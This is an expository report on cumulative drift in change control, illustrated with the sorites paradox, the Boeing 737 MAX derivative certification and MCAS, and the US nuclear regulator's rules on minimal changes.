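# Cumulative drift: how a series of small approved changes can produce a substantially different system

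## How can a series of acceptable changes add up to an unacceptable system?

Cumulative drift is the total difference between a system and an earlier approved version of it, after many changes that reviewers each judged acceptable. It can arise wherever an organisation keeps altering a dangerous system it runs, such as an airliner, a nuclear plant, a medical device or a family of AI models. Reviewers usually look at one change at a time and compare the altered system with the one in service today. After dozens of such reviews, the result can be a system that the same reviewers would have rejected if they had been shown all the changes at once. This can happen even if nobody lied, cut corners or misjudged any single change.

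### How organisations control change

Change control is the procedure an organisation follows to alter a system. Johnson, Dempsey and colleagues (2011), in *Guide for Security-Focused Configuration Management of Information Systems*, describe a typical version, written for US federal agencies. Their version starts from a baseline, a set of specifications that the organisation has formally reviewed and agreed, and that "can be changed only through change control procedures". People compare proposed changes against this baseline. When someone requests a change, staff record the request, analyse the change's effect on security, test it, and take the results to a board, which can approve the change or ask for extra safeguards first. Staff then make the change, check that it went in correctly and close the request.

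An organisation can list some kinds of change in advance as exempt or pre-approved, and staff may then make them without further analysis or going to the board. The board judges whether each change it reviews is small enough, whereas whoever wrote the list made that judgement once for a whole class of changes. Unless the list also limits how many of these changes staff can make, the five-hundredth is treated the same as the first.

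After a change is approved, staff update the baseline to match the altered system, and this step matters most for drift. According to the text of a federal security control reproduced by Open Security Architecture, a website on security design, maintaining baselines means creating new ones as systems change. This is sensible, since a board cannot judge a proposed change without knowing what it is currently running. But it also means that the next proposal is compared with the most recently approved version, which this report calls rolling comparison. None of the steps that Johnson and colleagues list includes a comparison with anything older. Routine monitoring checks the running system against the current baseline, so it catches unapproved changes but not the approved ones, which are already in the baseline.

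### Why "no real difference" does not carry over

A relation is transitive if it carries over from link to link along a chain. "Taller than" is transitive: if Ann is taller than Ben and Ben is taller than Carl, Ann is taller than Carl. Philosophers have long known that "not meaningfully different from" is not transitive, which is why rolling comparison is unsafe.

The oldest demonstration is the sorites paradox, usually credited to Eubulides in the fourth century BC and named after the Greek word for a heap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* presents it as a chain of small inferences. One grain of wheat does not make a heap. If one grain does not, two do not; if two do not, three do not; and so on, until we reach the absurd conclusion that a million grains do not make a heap. Each inference relies on what philosophers call tolerance, the idea that a word that applies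 to one thing also applies to anything only very slightly different.

Philosophers disagree about where the argument fails. Some hold that there is a sharp boundary between heaps and non-heaps but that nobody can find it. Supervaluationists, who test a vague claim against every reasonable way of making its words precise, say the general rule that one more grain never matters is false, even though no particular grain makes it false. Their answer suits a long approval history rather well, because investigators looking for the mistaken approval may not find one, and the fault may lie in the rule that every approval followed.

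Luce (1956), in *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination*, showed that the problem of the heap arises with preferences as well as with words. Economists had generally assumed that indifference is transitive, and Luce built a theory without that assumption. Suzuki (2010), in *Prolegomena to Threshold Utility Maximiser's Preference Logic*, recounts Luce's example of a coffee drinker who prefers one cube of sugar to five. The drinker is given 401 cups. The first contains one cube, and each of the others contains a hundredth of a cube more than the cup before it, so the last contains five. The drinker cannot tell any cup from its neighbour and is indifferent between them, but still prefers the first cup to the last.

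The formal version is short. Give each option x a value u(x), and let δ be the smallest difference that registers. The drinker prefers x to y only when

u(x) > u(y) + δ

and is indifferent whenever the two values lie within δ of each other. Set δ at 1 and take three cups with values 0, 0.6 and 1.2. The first and second are indistinguishable, and so are the second and third, but the gap between the first and third is 1.2, which registers. In general, n steps that each stay within δ can cover a distance of up to nδ. Read δ as a reviewer's "small enough" and this becomes a description of rolling comparison. Tightening the threshold does not cure it. Halve δ, and the same journey takes twice as many approvals.

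In the sugar-in-coffee case, nobody gains by moving along the row. Warren Quinn's self-torturer, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), adds a motive. A person carries an implanted device with settings from 0 to 1,000, each slightly more painful than the last. Once a week he may move up one setting and collect $10,000, but he may never move back. The extra pain is negligible each time and the money is not, so he keeps moving up, and he may reach a setting at which he would gladly give up all the money to return to zero. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* calls cases like this, in which each choice seems to serve one's concerns but the series does not, dynamic choice problems. Like the self-torturer's moves, most proposed changes to real systems offer some benefit.

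### The arithmetic of many small steps

Suppose a system has a safety margin, such as the extra load a beam can bear beyond what it normally carries, and reviewers accept any change that keeps at least 98% of the current margin. After thirty changes that each use the full allowance, 0.98^30, or about 55%, of the original margin remains. The thirty-fifth change takes it below half. An instrument with an error of 3% might not detect any single loss, but it would easily detect the total.

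That calculation assumes that every change pushes the same way. If each change moves some property of the system by one unit, thirty changes in the same direction move it 30 units from the start. If each change is instead equally likely to go up or down, independently of the others, most of the movement cancels. The square of the final distance is the sum of the thirty squared changes, which is 30, plus a cross-product for every pair of changes, and the cross-products average out to zero. The average squared distance is therefore 30, and the typical distance is its square root, about 5.5 units. The same holds when a system has many properties and the changes scatter in all directions among them.

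A mild tendency in one direction is more realistic than perfect alignment or pure chance. The last column below shows the case where 60% of steps go one way and 40% go the other.

| Number of changes | Margin left if each change keeps 98% | Distance, all steps aligned | Typical distance, random steps | Average net movement, 60/40 lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82% | 10 | 3.2 | 2 |
| 30 | 55% | 30 | 5.5 | 6 |
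| 100 | 13% | 100 | 10 | 20 |
| 300 | 0.2% | 300 | 17 | 60 |

After thirty changes, the lean has moved the system about 6 units, which is hard to tell from the scatter that chance alone would produce. After three hundred changes, it has moved the system 60 units, whereas chance alone would account for about 17. A short record of approvals can therefore look like harmless noise even when the lean is present.

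Changes are likely to reduce a system's margin more often than they increase it. People usually propose changes to make a system faster, cheaper or more capable, and much of what looks like waste in a working system is slack that also serves as margin. Even if engineers proposed increases and reductions in margin equally often, managers would tend to keep the changes that saved money. A review with a fixed threshold then blocks the large losses and lets the small ones through. The need for approval also encourages people to make changes smaller. If a 2% loss is allowed under a standing permission but an 8% loss has to go before a board, a team in a hurry has a reason to make four changes of 2%.

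### Four ways the total goes wrong

Accumulation on a single measure, as in the example above, is the simplest of four mechanisms. The other three would still operate even if every margin stayed the same. Industrial safety provides examples of all four. *Creeping Changes* (Goff, Wilday and Holroyd, 2015), from Britain's Health and Safety Laboratory, collects cases from offshore oil and gas and from major accidents. Most of these cases are gradual deteriorations that nobody assessed, whereas in the drift discussed here every change is reviewed. The cases are therefore evidence of how small changes combine, but they provide little evidence of how often reviewed changes do so.

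The Nimrod, a Royal Air Force patrol aircraft, is an example of accumulation. Its fuel leaks rose fourfold between 1983 and 2006, to around 40 a year, but nobody noticed because nobody analysed the trend. In September 2006, fuel from a leak or an overflow caught fire on one Nimrod over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died.

Changes can also interact. On one offshore installation, workers put up a scaffolding pole directly in front of a deluge nozzle meant to spray a pressure vessel with water in a fire. The pole and the nozzle may each be sound, so a reviewer who looks only at the part that changed will find nothing wrong. Goff and colleagues similarly warn that the effects of formally reviewed changes can combine if reviewers do not examine them carefully. The number of possible combinations grows quickly. Twenty changes make 190 pairs (20 × 19 ÷ 2), and the twentieth change alone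 adds 19 of them. Suppose, for illustration, that one change in a hundred is harmful by itself and that one pair in a hundred is harmful together, all independently. The chance of at least one harmful change among the twenty is then about 18%, while the chance of at least one harmful pair, which a review confined to the changed part would miss, is about 85%.

A third mechanism can operate even when no change is flawed, because an assumption behind earlier approvals stops being true. The fluids from an oil reservoir change over the years, and operators have to adjust the process settings to keep alarms and safety systems working as intended. Goff and colleagues report that operators do not always do so. An alarm setting that was right for the old fluid can be wrong for the new one, even though nobody has changed the setting.

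Finally, organisations rely on old evidence that no longer describes the system. Offshore control diagrams often fail to match the actual control system, sometimes because nobody redrew them after modifications. A careful safety analysis based on such an outdated diagram may be correct only for the plant as it was before the modifications. Regulators approved the Boeing 737 MAX airliner as a derivative of a 1960s design, and a central question was how far old approvals should count for a new design.

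### Keeping something still to compare with

The coffee drinker could detect the drift by keeping the first cup and tasting each new one against it. The equivalent in change control is a fixed reference, an earlier, fully assessed version to compare every later version with. An organisation can then set a cumulative limit on the total change since that reference, however small the individual steps. If the limit on lost margin is 10% and each change removes 2% of what remains, five changes fit and the sixth does not, because it would leave 88.6% of the original margin. Statisticians have also designed approval policies with guarantees about errors over a whole series of changes.

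A cumulative limit works only for quantities that somebody measures. It would have worked well for fuel leaks, but it would do little about the scaffolding pole, the alarm setting or the outdated drawing, since these may not change any measured quantity until they cause a problem. To catch changes like these, an organisation has to re-baseline: assess the present system as a whole, without relying on its history, and make it the new fixed reference. The assessors judge whether the system is acceptable in itself, rather than whether it is close to an acceptable one. This takes time and testing. Re-baselining also restarts the allowance under any cumulative limit, so after a perfunctory assessment the organisation is back to rolling comparison in larger steps.

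Rolling comparison is still useful alongside these measures. It takes few resources, and when a fault appears just after an update, the difference from the previous version is the natural place to look for the cause.

Drift can also improve a system. Many of the changes that Johnson and colleagues have in mind are patches that correct flaws or answer new threats, and a computer system frozen at its fixed reference would keep every weakness that attackers have discovered since. Small improvements also compound, so thirty changes that each add 2% to a margin leave it 81% larger. A measure of total distance does not distinguish improvement from deterioration, and a system far from its reference may be much safer than the reference was. A large total is therefore a reason to look at the whole system again, but it does not prove that the system has got worse.

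## What went wrong when the Boeing 737 MAX was approved as a derivative?

The Boeing 737 MAX entered service in 2017 as the latest in a fifty-year series of approved changes to one airliner. Two of them crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Official inquiries recorded in unusual detail what reviewers had examined and what they had passed over. Investigators and experts still disagree about how much to blame the aircraft's status as a derivative, meaning a new version of a design that a regulator has already approved.

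### Type certificates and the rules behind them

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves an aircraft design by issuing a type certificate. A manufacturer that wants to alter the design can usually apply for an amended type certificate, which adds the altered design, called a derivative, to the existing approval. Each design must meet a set of rules called its certification basis, which specifies the version of each rule by date. The FAA keeps tightening its rules, and a new design has to meet those in force when the manufacturer applies, whereas a derivative can meet a mixture of new and old ones.

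The FAA's changed product rule determines which parts of a modified design must meet the latest rules and which may meet older ones. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a team from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, described this process in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), after the FAA asked it to examine how the agency had certified the MAX's flight controls. By default, the changed parts of a design and any parts the change affects must meet the latest rules, and nobody has to reassess the rest. The manufacturer may keep to an older version of a rule if the change is not significant, if it does not affect the part in question, or if meeting the newer version would be impractical or add little to safety.

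A manufacturer needs a new certificate only if a change is so extensive that the FAA would have to investigate nearly the whole design again. The review team found that FAA guidance on this threshold focuses on large structural changes and does not treat changes in software or in the pilots' role as substantial. When the FAA (1997) proposed the modern version of this rule, it warned that a series of small changes can add up to a substantially different product.

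### Fifty years on one certificate

The FAA issued the first 737 certificate in December 1967 and had amended it 13 times by early 2020, once for each new model, according to the *Official Report of the Special Committee* (2020). The US Transportation Secretary appointed the committee of five aviation experts after the crashes to review the FAA's certification process. Each new generation of the 737 had new engines, was quieter, flew further and burned less fuel.

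| Generation | Models and years of approval | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 737-100, -200, -200C (1967–1968) | First design |
| Classic | 737-300, -400, -500 (1984–1990) | New engines, longer fuselage on most models |
| Next Generation | 737-600 to -900ER (1997–2007) | New engines, larger wing, new cockpit displays |
| MAX | MAX 8, MAX 9 (2017–2018) | Larger engines in a new position, new winglets, reshaped tail cone, electronically controlled spoilers, larger displays, new flight-control software |

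Boeing's baseline for the MAX was the 737-800, approved in 1998. Because this was a rolling comparison, nobody had to add up the differences between the MAX and the 737 of 1967. The certification basis started from that of the 737-800, parts of which dated back to 1967. The FAA added the rules in force when Boeing applied, which the committee dates to January 2012, but only for the parts that the changes affected and with exceptions for about 40 rules. One exception concerned the system that alerts pilots to faults. Boeing argued that the MAX should resemble the Next Generation models because differences between the two might confuse pilots.

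Boeing listed 12 significant changes in its application. Several followed directly from the engines, such as a longer nose landing gear and a stronger wing. The software at the centre of both accidents was included under the eleventh item, "system revisions", rather than listed separately.

### How MCAS changed within one project

The 737 sits close to the ground, so Boeing had to mount the MAX's larger engines further forward and higher than the old ones. In this position, the engine housings produce some lift and push the nose up when the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air, is large. Pilots expect the control column to become steadily heavier as they pull the nose higher, and US rules require it. Without correction, the MAX might have failed that requirement in tight, high-speed turns.

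Boeing's correction was software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a sensor on the side of the nose measured a high angle of attack, MCAS turned the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. The pilot then had to pull harder to hold the nose up. MCAS operated only while a pilot was flying manually with the wing flaps retracted. Boeing had already used a version of it on a military tanker, which is partly why its engineers did not regard it as new.

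Then, during test flights, Boeing found that the MAX also handled unacceptably as it approached a stall at low speed. (In a stall, the angle of attack is so large that the wing loses much of its lift.) Boeing therefore extended MCAS to low speeds. Slow air pushes less on a stabiliser, so the software had to turn it further for the same effect. Christopher Hart, who had chaired the Joint Authorities Technical Review, described MCAS as evolving from "a relatively benign system to a much more aggressive system" in *Testimony Submitted to the Senate Commerce, Science and Transportation Committee* (Hart, 2019). The review's findings on the successive versions were as follows.

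| Version of the MCAS requirements | Content | Safety analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Revision C | High-speed settings only, as on the tanker | Boeing carried one out |
| Revision D | Low-speed settings added during flight tests | None on record |
| Revision E | The version that the FAA certified | None on record |

Boeing had judged high speed to be the critical case, so it concluded that the low-speed extension needed no new assessment. The certification plans and the preliminary safety assessment did not describe the extension. The fifty-year chain of 737 models therefore contained a much shorter chain of three software revisions, in which evidence about one version was used in place of evidence about the next.

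MCAS also relied on one sensor at a time, although the aircraft carried two. The sensors had not changed since the previous generation, and MCAS did not affect them, so they were neither part of the change nor in an area affected by it. But they could affect MCAS. On earlier models, a faulty sensor could give pilots false readings and warnings, and on the MAX it could also make MCAS move the stabiliser. The Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended that reviewers also look at "areas affecting a change".

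The software had no limit on the total movement it could command. According to the FAA's (2020) summary of its later review of the aircraft, each MCAS command turned the stabiliser by a fixed amount from wherever it was. If a pilot corrected this with the electric trim switch and then let go, MCAS reset. If the false reading persisted, it turned the stabiliser again five seconds later. After several such commands, the crew could no longer keep the nose up with the control column alone. Boeing had considered repeated activations and concluded that they were no worse than one, because it assumed that the crew would fully undo each movement before the next.

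Boeing's calculation of how rarely MCAS would fail was also generous. Boeing classed an MCAS failure as "hazardous", which meant its probability could be no higher than one in ten million. To reach that figure, Boeing multiplied the probability of the failure itself by a one-in-a-thousand chance that the aircraft would be in the relevant range of flight conditions. The failure could therefore be a thousand times more likely and still meet the target. The review team said this was not standard practice and that the one-in-a-thousand figure was meant to help select flight tests.

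Nobody assessed MCAS as a single, complete function. Many of Boeing's submissions were revised from documents for the previous generation, so the description of MCAS was scattered across several of them. Boeing also reused parts of the older safety assessment without checking carefully enough that they still applied. Some FAA staff knew about MCAS, but the information reached separate groups in pieces. The review team believed that if the FAA's specialists had known all the details, they would probably have required a special study of this unusual use of the stabiliser. The study would probably have revealed that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, the surface the pilot moves with the control column.

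### What the accidents revealed about pilots' reactions

Lion Air Flight 610 crashed shortly after leaving Jakarta on 29 October 2018. A repair shop had miscalibrated one of its angle-of-attack sensors, and the false reading activated MCAS. Nine days later, the FAA ordered airlines to give crews a revised procedure for uncommanded stabiliser movement. Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, again after a false reading from one sensor. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later.

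Boeing's case for MCAS relied heavily on pilots responding quickly to a malfunction. FAA guidance for test flights often allows one second for a pilot to recognise a malfunction and three more to react. The review team found that manufacturers seemed to treat these four seconds as a design assumption. MCAS moved the stabiliser 0.27 degrees per second, or 1.08 degrees in four seconds, which Boeing expected a pilot to overcome easily.

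The review team found no studies to support the FAA's timings. The three-second figure went back at least to guidance from 1968, when crews watched their autopilots constantly. A NASA study had found that airline pilots took substantially longer, even for events they expected. Test pilots also know which fault is coming and how to respond, whereas a crew on an ordinary flight has to work it out. On the MAX, a faulty sensor could set off several other warnings while MCAS was turning the stabiliser, and Boeing's analysis had not properly accounted for them. The alert meant to tell pilots that the two sensors disagreed worked only if the airline had bought an optional display.

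Hart noted that a different crew had dealt with the same failure on the Lion Air aircraft the day before it crashed. That is evidence that the failure was survivable, but a safety case that depends on pilots has to hold for slower crews too. The weakness was already known. In 2006, the NTSB, the US accident investigation agency, had criticised safety assessments that left out failures in the interaction between people and systems.

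### The aim of avoiding simulator training

Pilots qualified on one 737 model need only "differences training" to fly another. The FAA grades this training by level, and level B can be done with computer-based lessons and no simulator. Simulator sessions cost airlines money and take pilots off the schedule, so Boeing had a strong commercial reason to keep the training for the MAX at level B.

During negotiations over training, FAA staff raised the concern that the cumulative effect of all the system changes might call for more than level B training. Boeing replied that its earlier amended certificates set no precedent for considering the changes together and that the FAA's guidance did not require it. The FAA accepted that answer on 26 January 2016. This exchange bears more directly on cumulative drift than anything else in the record, because the lack of precedent for adding up the changes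 became a reason not to do so.

At about the same time, Boeing removed the description of MCAS from its draft manual for flight crews, without a formal process for getting agreement from specialists in every relevant field. The FAA board that set the training requirements therefore did not fully understand what MCAS did and could not properly judge what pilots needed to know. Boeing had also assumed that MAX pilots would have experience flying the previous generation of 737. But some airlines, such as Air Canada, had never bought a 737 before, and the first officer of the Ethiopian aircraft had gone straight to the MAX.

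It is unclear whether simulator training would have prevented the crashes. A session with repeated MCAS activations would probably have helped, but somebody would first have had to recognise repeated activation as a danger, and Boeing's safety analysis had dismissed that danger.

### Did derivative status cause the failure?

There is a fairly direct case that approving the MAX as a derivative contributed to what went wrong. Reviewers looked at changes and the areas they affected, which left out the sensor that MCAS relied on. Boeing could submit revisions of old documents and carry over old assumptions about how crews respond to a faulty sensor, even though MCAS had made those assumptions unsafe. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the changed product rule. It also found that the rule worked for "discrete changes" but did not adequately address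 cumulative effects, how systems work together, or how pilots interact with them. The team wanted reviewers to assess how every change affects the whole aircraft, including its crew. It also wanted criteria for deciding when an old design can no longer support the safety advances in newer rules.

The Special Committee came to a different view after asking a wide range of people in industry and government whether a new certificate would have meant closer scrutiny or a safer aircraft. The experts consistently said no. MCAS was a change, so it was already within the scope of the review. A new certificate would have added an examination of the unchanged parts, most of which had long and good service records. It would not have altered the guidance on pilots' reaction times, which also applied to new designs. The committee also pointed out that regulators had amended the certificate of the Airbus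 A320 family 43 times, so the 737's 13 amendments were not unusual.

This evidence is somewhat weak. The committee collected opinions about events that nobody can rerun, and some came from people who had worked on the MAX's certification. It described its work as collaborative rather than investigatory, and it did not evaluate the aircraft technically. Peter DeFazio, who chaired the House committee investigating the MAX, responded that "346 people died because the system failed", according to FreightWaves' *Experts' review defends FAA certification process that approved 737 MAX*. The count of Airbus amendments is also of little use unless we know how large the changes were.

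The committee offered reassurance by describing MCAS as an extension of the 737's speed trim system, which had 200 million flight hours behind it. But the aircraft had flown those hours without MCAS, so they were evidence about the older system. The committee also conceded much to the other side by concluding that reviewers should have to consider how a change fits with the rest of the aircraft and the combined effect of many changes over time.

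*Why plane certification still needs to be fixed*, a commentary in Wings, suggested a simpler remedy, which was to let manufacturers amend a certificate for only 20 years after the original approval. For the 737, that period would have ended in 1987, before every Next Generation and MAX model. The limit would also have affected Airbus, whose A320 was first approved in 1988 and whose re-engined version followed in 2015.

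In 2020, Congress required an independent study of two proposals: a time limit and a public record of every exception from the latest rules. The FAA gave the work to MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, as AviationPros reported in *As Boeing Pushes for Exemption for MAX 10, Report to FAA Critiques 737 Crew-alerting System*. MITRE found that a time limit would bring "no clear safety benefit", according to Aviation Week's *FAA's Amended Type Certificate Process Effective, Can Be Improved, Mitre Finds*. MITRE also advised keeping derivative approvals but applying newer safety-critical rules to them, according to Broderick's *Mitre Urges More Safety Focus In Derivative Evaluations*.

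MITRE's finding is a good argument against a time limit, but a weaker one against re-baselining. Years are a poor measure of change. A design might change very little in three decades, while MCAS changed in an important way within a single certification project. It is a separate question whether assessing the whole aircraft once enough change has built up would improve safety.

Derivative status made the mistake easier to make and harder to notice, but was probably not enough to cause it. The decisive omission was the failure to reassess MCAS after Revision D, and a manufacturer could make the same omission while certifying an entirely new aircraft. The MAX is therefore better evidence of drift across three software revisions than of drift across fifty years of 737s. The longer design history still mattered because it fixed the aircraft's low stance, which led to the new engine position,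 and because it supplied the old documents and assumptions.

### What delegation, disclosure and commercial pressure explain

Under delegation, the FAA authorises some of a manufacturer's employees to approve work on its behalf. For the MAX, it initially kept 58 of the 93 certification plans and delegated the other 35 to the unit of these employees at Boeing. It delegated more work as the project went on, including safety documents for MCAS. The unit had about 1,500 people, while the FAA office that oversaw it had 45, including 24 engineers. The review team believed that FAA involvement in certifying MCAS would probably have led to a safer design. It also found signs that Boeing had put undue pressure on employees doing this work. The Special Committee defended delegation as effective, though it too wanted action on undue pressure.

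Delegation helps explain why no independent specialist caught the error, but it would also have applied to a new certificate. Boeing's delegated unit also worked on the 787, an entirely new design.

Disclosure was a separate failure. The FAA's knowledge of MCAS was out of date, and its reviewers could not judge changes they did not know about. This could happen under any kind of certificate, though it is more likely with a derivative because the documents are scattered. Congress chose a remedy that covers both new and amended certificates. Under the FAA's proposed rule, *Disclosure of Safety Critical Information* (2024), manufacturers of large airliners would have to submit certain safety-critical information and keep it up to date.

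Commercial pressure is harder to separate from derivative status, because much of a derivative's commercial value comes from its similarity to the aircraft airlines already have. A manufacturer that promises its customers little extra training has a reason to describe each change as small. An entirely new aircraft would have removed most of that incentive, since its pilots would have needed full training anyway, but its manufacturer would still have faced deadlines and costs.

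### The repaired MAX and the MAX 7

The grounding lasted 20 months, during which the FAA handled every MCAS approval itself. By August 2020, its staff had spent more than 60,000 hours on the review. Boeing rewrote the software so that MCAS compares both sensors and acts only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high. Boeing also gave MCAS the cumulative limit it had lacked, so that the software stops moving the stabiliser before the pilot loses control of the aircraft's pitch.

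Boeing and the FAA also carried out the integrated safety assessment that nobody had done before, and found another fault. In an extremely unlikely failure of the flight control computer, safety would have depended on a quick reaction from the crew. The FAA listed this fault separately from the problems found in the accident data. The finding is some of the best evidence for assessing a function as a whole, because neither the step-by-step reviews nor the crashes had revealed the danger.

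The FAA nevertheless kept the amended certificate. On 3 August 2026, it approved the MAX 7, a smaller member of the family, as another amendment, after what the FAA (2026) called "almost a decade of extensive review". Its staff performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, safety assessments, human factors and crew alerting. Before approval, the FAA required updates to the flight-control software and alerting system, and a redesigned engine anti-ice system. The redesign prevents the engine inlet from overheating, which might weaken the surrounding structure.

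The alerting system was one of the areas where the first MAX had been exempt from the latest rule. The FAA attributed these improvements to the 2020 law and to recommendations by accident investigators. In 2026, an advisory committee was still considering reform of the changed product rule itself, including the idea of measuring accumulated change against a fully assessed design, called a "reference type design" (Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee, *CPR ARC Phase 2 Addendum*, 2026).

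## How do nuclear change rules deal with cumulative effects?

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) discussed cumulative drift when it rewrote its main rule on changes to nuclear plants in 1998 and 1999. It first proposed that plant owners report the combined effect of their small changes, then dropped the idea after owners called it burdensome. The final rule sets a firm limit on some kinds of accumulated change but lets other kinds build up without anyone measuring the total.

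### What a plant owner may change without asking

Since 1962, section 50.59 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR 50.59) has allowed owners to alter a plant or its procedures, or run a test, without the NRC's prior approval, unless the change meets one of the listed criteria. If it does, the owner must apply for a licence amendment, and the public can then ask for a hearing. Owners also need an amendment to alter the technical specifications, the operating limits that form part of the licence.

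The NRC's final rule, *Changes, Tests, and Experiments* (1999), contains eight criteria. To apply them, owners compare the change with the plant's safety analysis report, which describes the plant, the accidents it has to withstand and the calculations showing that it can. The NRC relies on this report when granting the licence, and owners of power reactors must then update it at least every two years to include the effects of later changes.

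| Subject | The owner needs an amendment if the change would | Point of comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Accident frequency | Cause more than a minimal increase in how often a known accident happens | Current report |
| Equipment failure | Cause more than a minimal increase in the likelihood that important equipment fails | Current report |
| Consequences of accidents | Cause more than a minimal increase in the radiation dose | Current report, with fixed dose limits |
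| Consequences of equipment failures | Cause more than a minimal increase in the radiation dose | Current report, with fixed dose limits |
| New accidents | Make a different type of accident possible | Accidents in the current report |
| New failures | Make possible an equipment failure with a different result | Failures in the current report |
| Barriers | Exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that contains radioactive material | Limit from the licensing review |
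| Methods | Depart from the method of calculation in the report | Current method, or another that the NRC has approved |

Nuclear change rules mostly use rolling comparisons. The NRC wrote that changes must be "judged with respect to the existing facility, not the facility as originally described" at the time of licensing. It was discussing research and other non-power reactors, whose owners do not have to submit updates, but the same principle applies to power plants. Power plant owners must take account of changes made since their last update, so that each decision rests on accurate information. In response to concerns from two commenters, the NRC said they would not have to search all their past evaluations for the most cautious result and use that as the baseline.

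Many changes are never checked against the criteria. According to the NRC's *Changes, Tests, and Experiments* (2021), a chapter of the agency's inspection manual, a change can "screen out", meaning the owner can make it without a full evaluation, if it does not affect what a piece of equipment has to do, how operators control it or the analysis showing that it works. The manual also instructs inspectors to understand why the NRC originally approved the licence, which gives them an older point of comparison than the current report.

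### From any increase to a minimal increase

Before the 1999 revision, an owner needed approval if the probability or consequences of an accident "may be increased". Read literally, this covered every change whose effect was uncertain, so owners had to prove that an increase was impossible even when they had no reason to expect one. In 1989, the industry wrote more lenient guidance for itself, which the NRC neither endorsed nor rejected. Owners and inspectors then disagreed about which changes broke the rule. In 1997, the industry's trade association, the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), submitted a revised guide, NEI 96-07, under which an increase counted only if it was discernible.

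The NRC concluded that the old wording did not allow this reading, but it agreed with the industry that strict interpretation was creating a lot of work with no clear benefit to safety. The agency therefore changed the test to "more than a minimal increase". It argued that the original licensing reviews had sorted accidents into broad classes, such as those likely to happen during a plant's life and those unlikely to. Reviewers had generally assumed that equipment would fail, rather than estimating how often it would. They would not have noticed a minimal increase, so it could not have changed their conclusions. The dose limits and calculations were also deliberately cautious.

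This is a good argument for allowing one minimal increase, but, as with the grains of wheat in the sorites paradox, it does not justify fifty. The NRC's 1998 proposed rule, *Changes, Tests, and Experiments*, warned that too high a threshold could erode safety margins without review, "particularly from the cumulative effect of more than one change".

The NRC never precisely defined a minimal increase in frequency. It accepted the test in NEI 96-07, under which an increase does not count if it is so small or uncertain that nobody can reasonably conclude that the probability has changed. It also agreed with commenters that the new rule gave owners more freedom than this test, but did not say how much more. The commissioners asked for a clearer definition, and NRC staff met NEI in March 1999 to discuss one. *Revisions to Requirements of 10 CFR Parts 50 and 72* (Travers, 1999), the staff paper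 that accompanied the final rule, reported that NEI could offer nothing more definite than its existing guide.

A 2000 revision of NEI 96-07 included figures for owners who calculate the effect of a change. An increase can count as minimal if it raises the frequency of an accident by no more than 10%, or if it no more than doubles the likelihood that a component fails. These limits apply to each change separately, so ten successive increases of 10% would multiply the frequency by about 2.6, and three doublings would make a component eight times as likely to fail. A series of changes would often fail another criterion sooner, because a component that fails much more often usually makes some accident more frequent too.

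### The proposal to report combined effects

In 1998, the NRC asked how it could prevent several minimal changes from adding up to an unacceptable result. Its answer relied partly on owners keeping their reports accurate, screening changes carefully and taking earlier changes into account. It also proposed requiring owners to describe, with each report update, "the net effect of all changes made since the last update" on accident probabilities, consequences and equipment performance. Each description would have covered up to two years of changes rather than all changes since licensing, but NRC staff could have combined them.

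Shirley Jackson, who chaired the NRC, suggested a stricter test for safety margins. Plant owners would have needed approval if a change, or "the net effect of multiple changes", brought the results of accident calculations closer to the limits than they were when the NRC licensed the plant. Without approval, a series of small changes could not have reduced the margin below its level at licensing. Jackson offered the test as a draft for discussion, and the NRC published it as one of several options. None of the commenters supported a test that allowed no reduction in margin.

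Most of the 60 submissions the NRC received came from the industry, including 35 from utilities with power reactors. Six came from individuals. Forty of the commenters endorsed NEI's response. Many objected to the proposed report on net effects, saying it would require extra evaluations and force them to quantify increases they had judged only qualitatively. They also pointed out that the existing updates already had to include the results of any new calculations. The NRC agreed that the burden was not justified, given the specific criteria it had adopted and the existing updates, and removed the requirement.

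That answer is reasonable for radiation doses. Each updated report contains the latest calculated dose, so anyone with the original report can work out the total change. The answer is much weaker for frequencies. If an owner decides ten times that an increase was too small to notice, there are no figures to add up, and the updated report may look the same as before. The commenters were right that measuring these increases would have cost money, but their objection also confirms that nobody was measuring them.

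The NRC was also concerned that an owner might package a harmful change with a beneficial one and argue that the two together needed no approval. Its 1998 proposal therefore allowed owners to treat several changes as one only if they depended on each other, for example if altering one system made it necessary to alter another. Evaluating changes separately prevents an improvement from hiding a harmful change, but it also makes it easier to miss two changes that are harmless individually and harmful together, unless the second evaluation properly accounts for the first change.

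### The arithmetic of the dose rule

For radiation doses, the NRC did define a minimal increase with a number. A change may use up to 10% of the margin that remains between the current calculated dose and the regulatory limit. In one of the agency's examples, an accident would give a person at the edge of the site a thyroid dose of 25 rem, a unit of radiation dose, and the limit is 300 rem. The margin is 275 rem, so a change may add 27.5 rem and bring the dose to 52.5. The following change may use 10% of the remaining 247.5 rem, and so on. After n changes that each use the whole allowance, the dose D is

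D(n) = 300 − 275 × 0.9^n

The dose gets closer to 300 rem with each change but never reaches it. After seven such changes, more than half of the original margin is gone.

The NRC had considered two other definitions in 1998. One was a fixed allowance of 0.5 rem per change. The other was a graduated scale that let a change add up to 10% of the limit while the dose was below half the limit, up to 5% while it was between 50% and 80%, and up to 1% above that. The table applies all three definitions to the same plant, assuming that every change uses its full allowance and that no lower guideline value applies.

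| Number of changes | Dose with 0.5 rem per change | Dose on the graduated scale | Dose under the adopted 10% rule | Original margin left under the adopted rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 rem | 25 rem | 25 rem | 100% |
| 1 | 25.5 rem | 55 rem | 52.5 rem | 90% |
| 5 | 27.5 rem | 175 rem | 138 rem | 59% |
| 10 | 30 rem | 250 rem | 204 rem | 35% |
| 20 | 35 rem | 280 rem | 267 rem | 12% |

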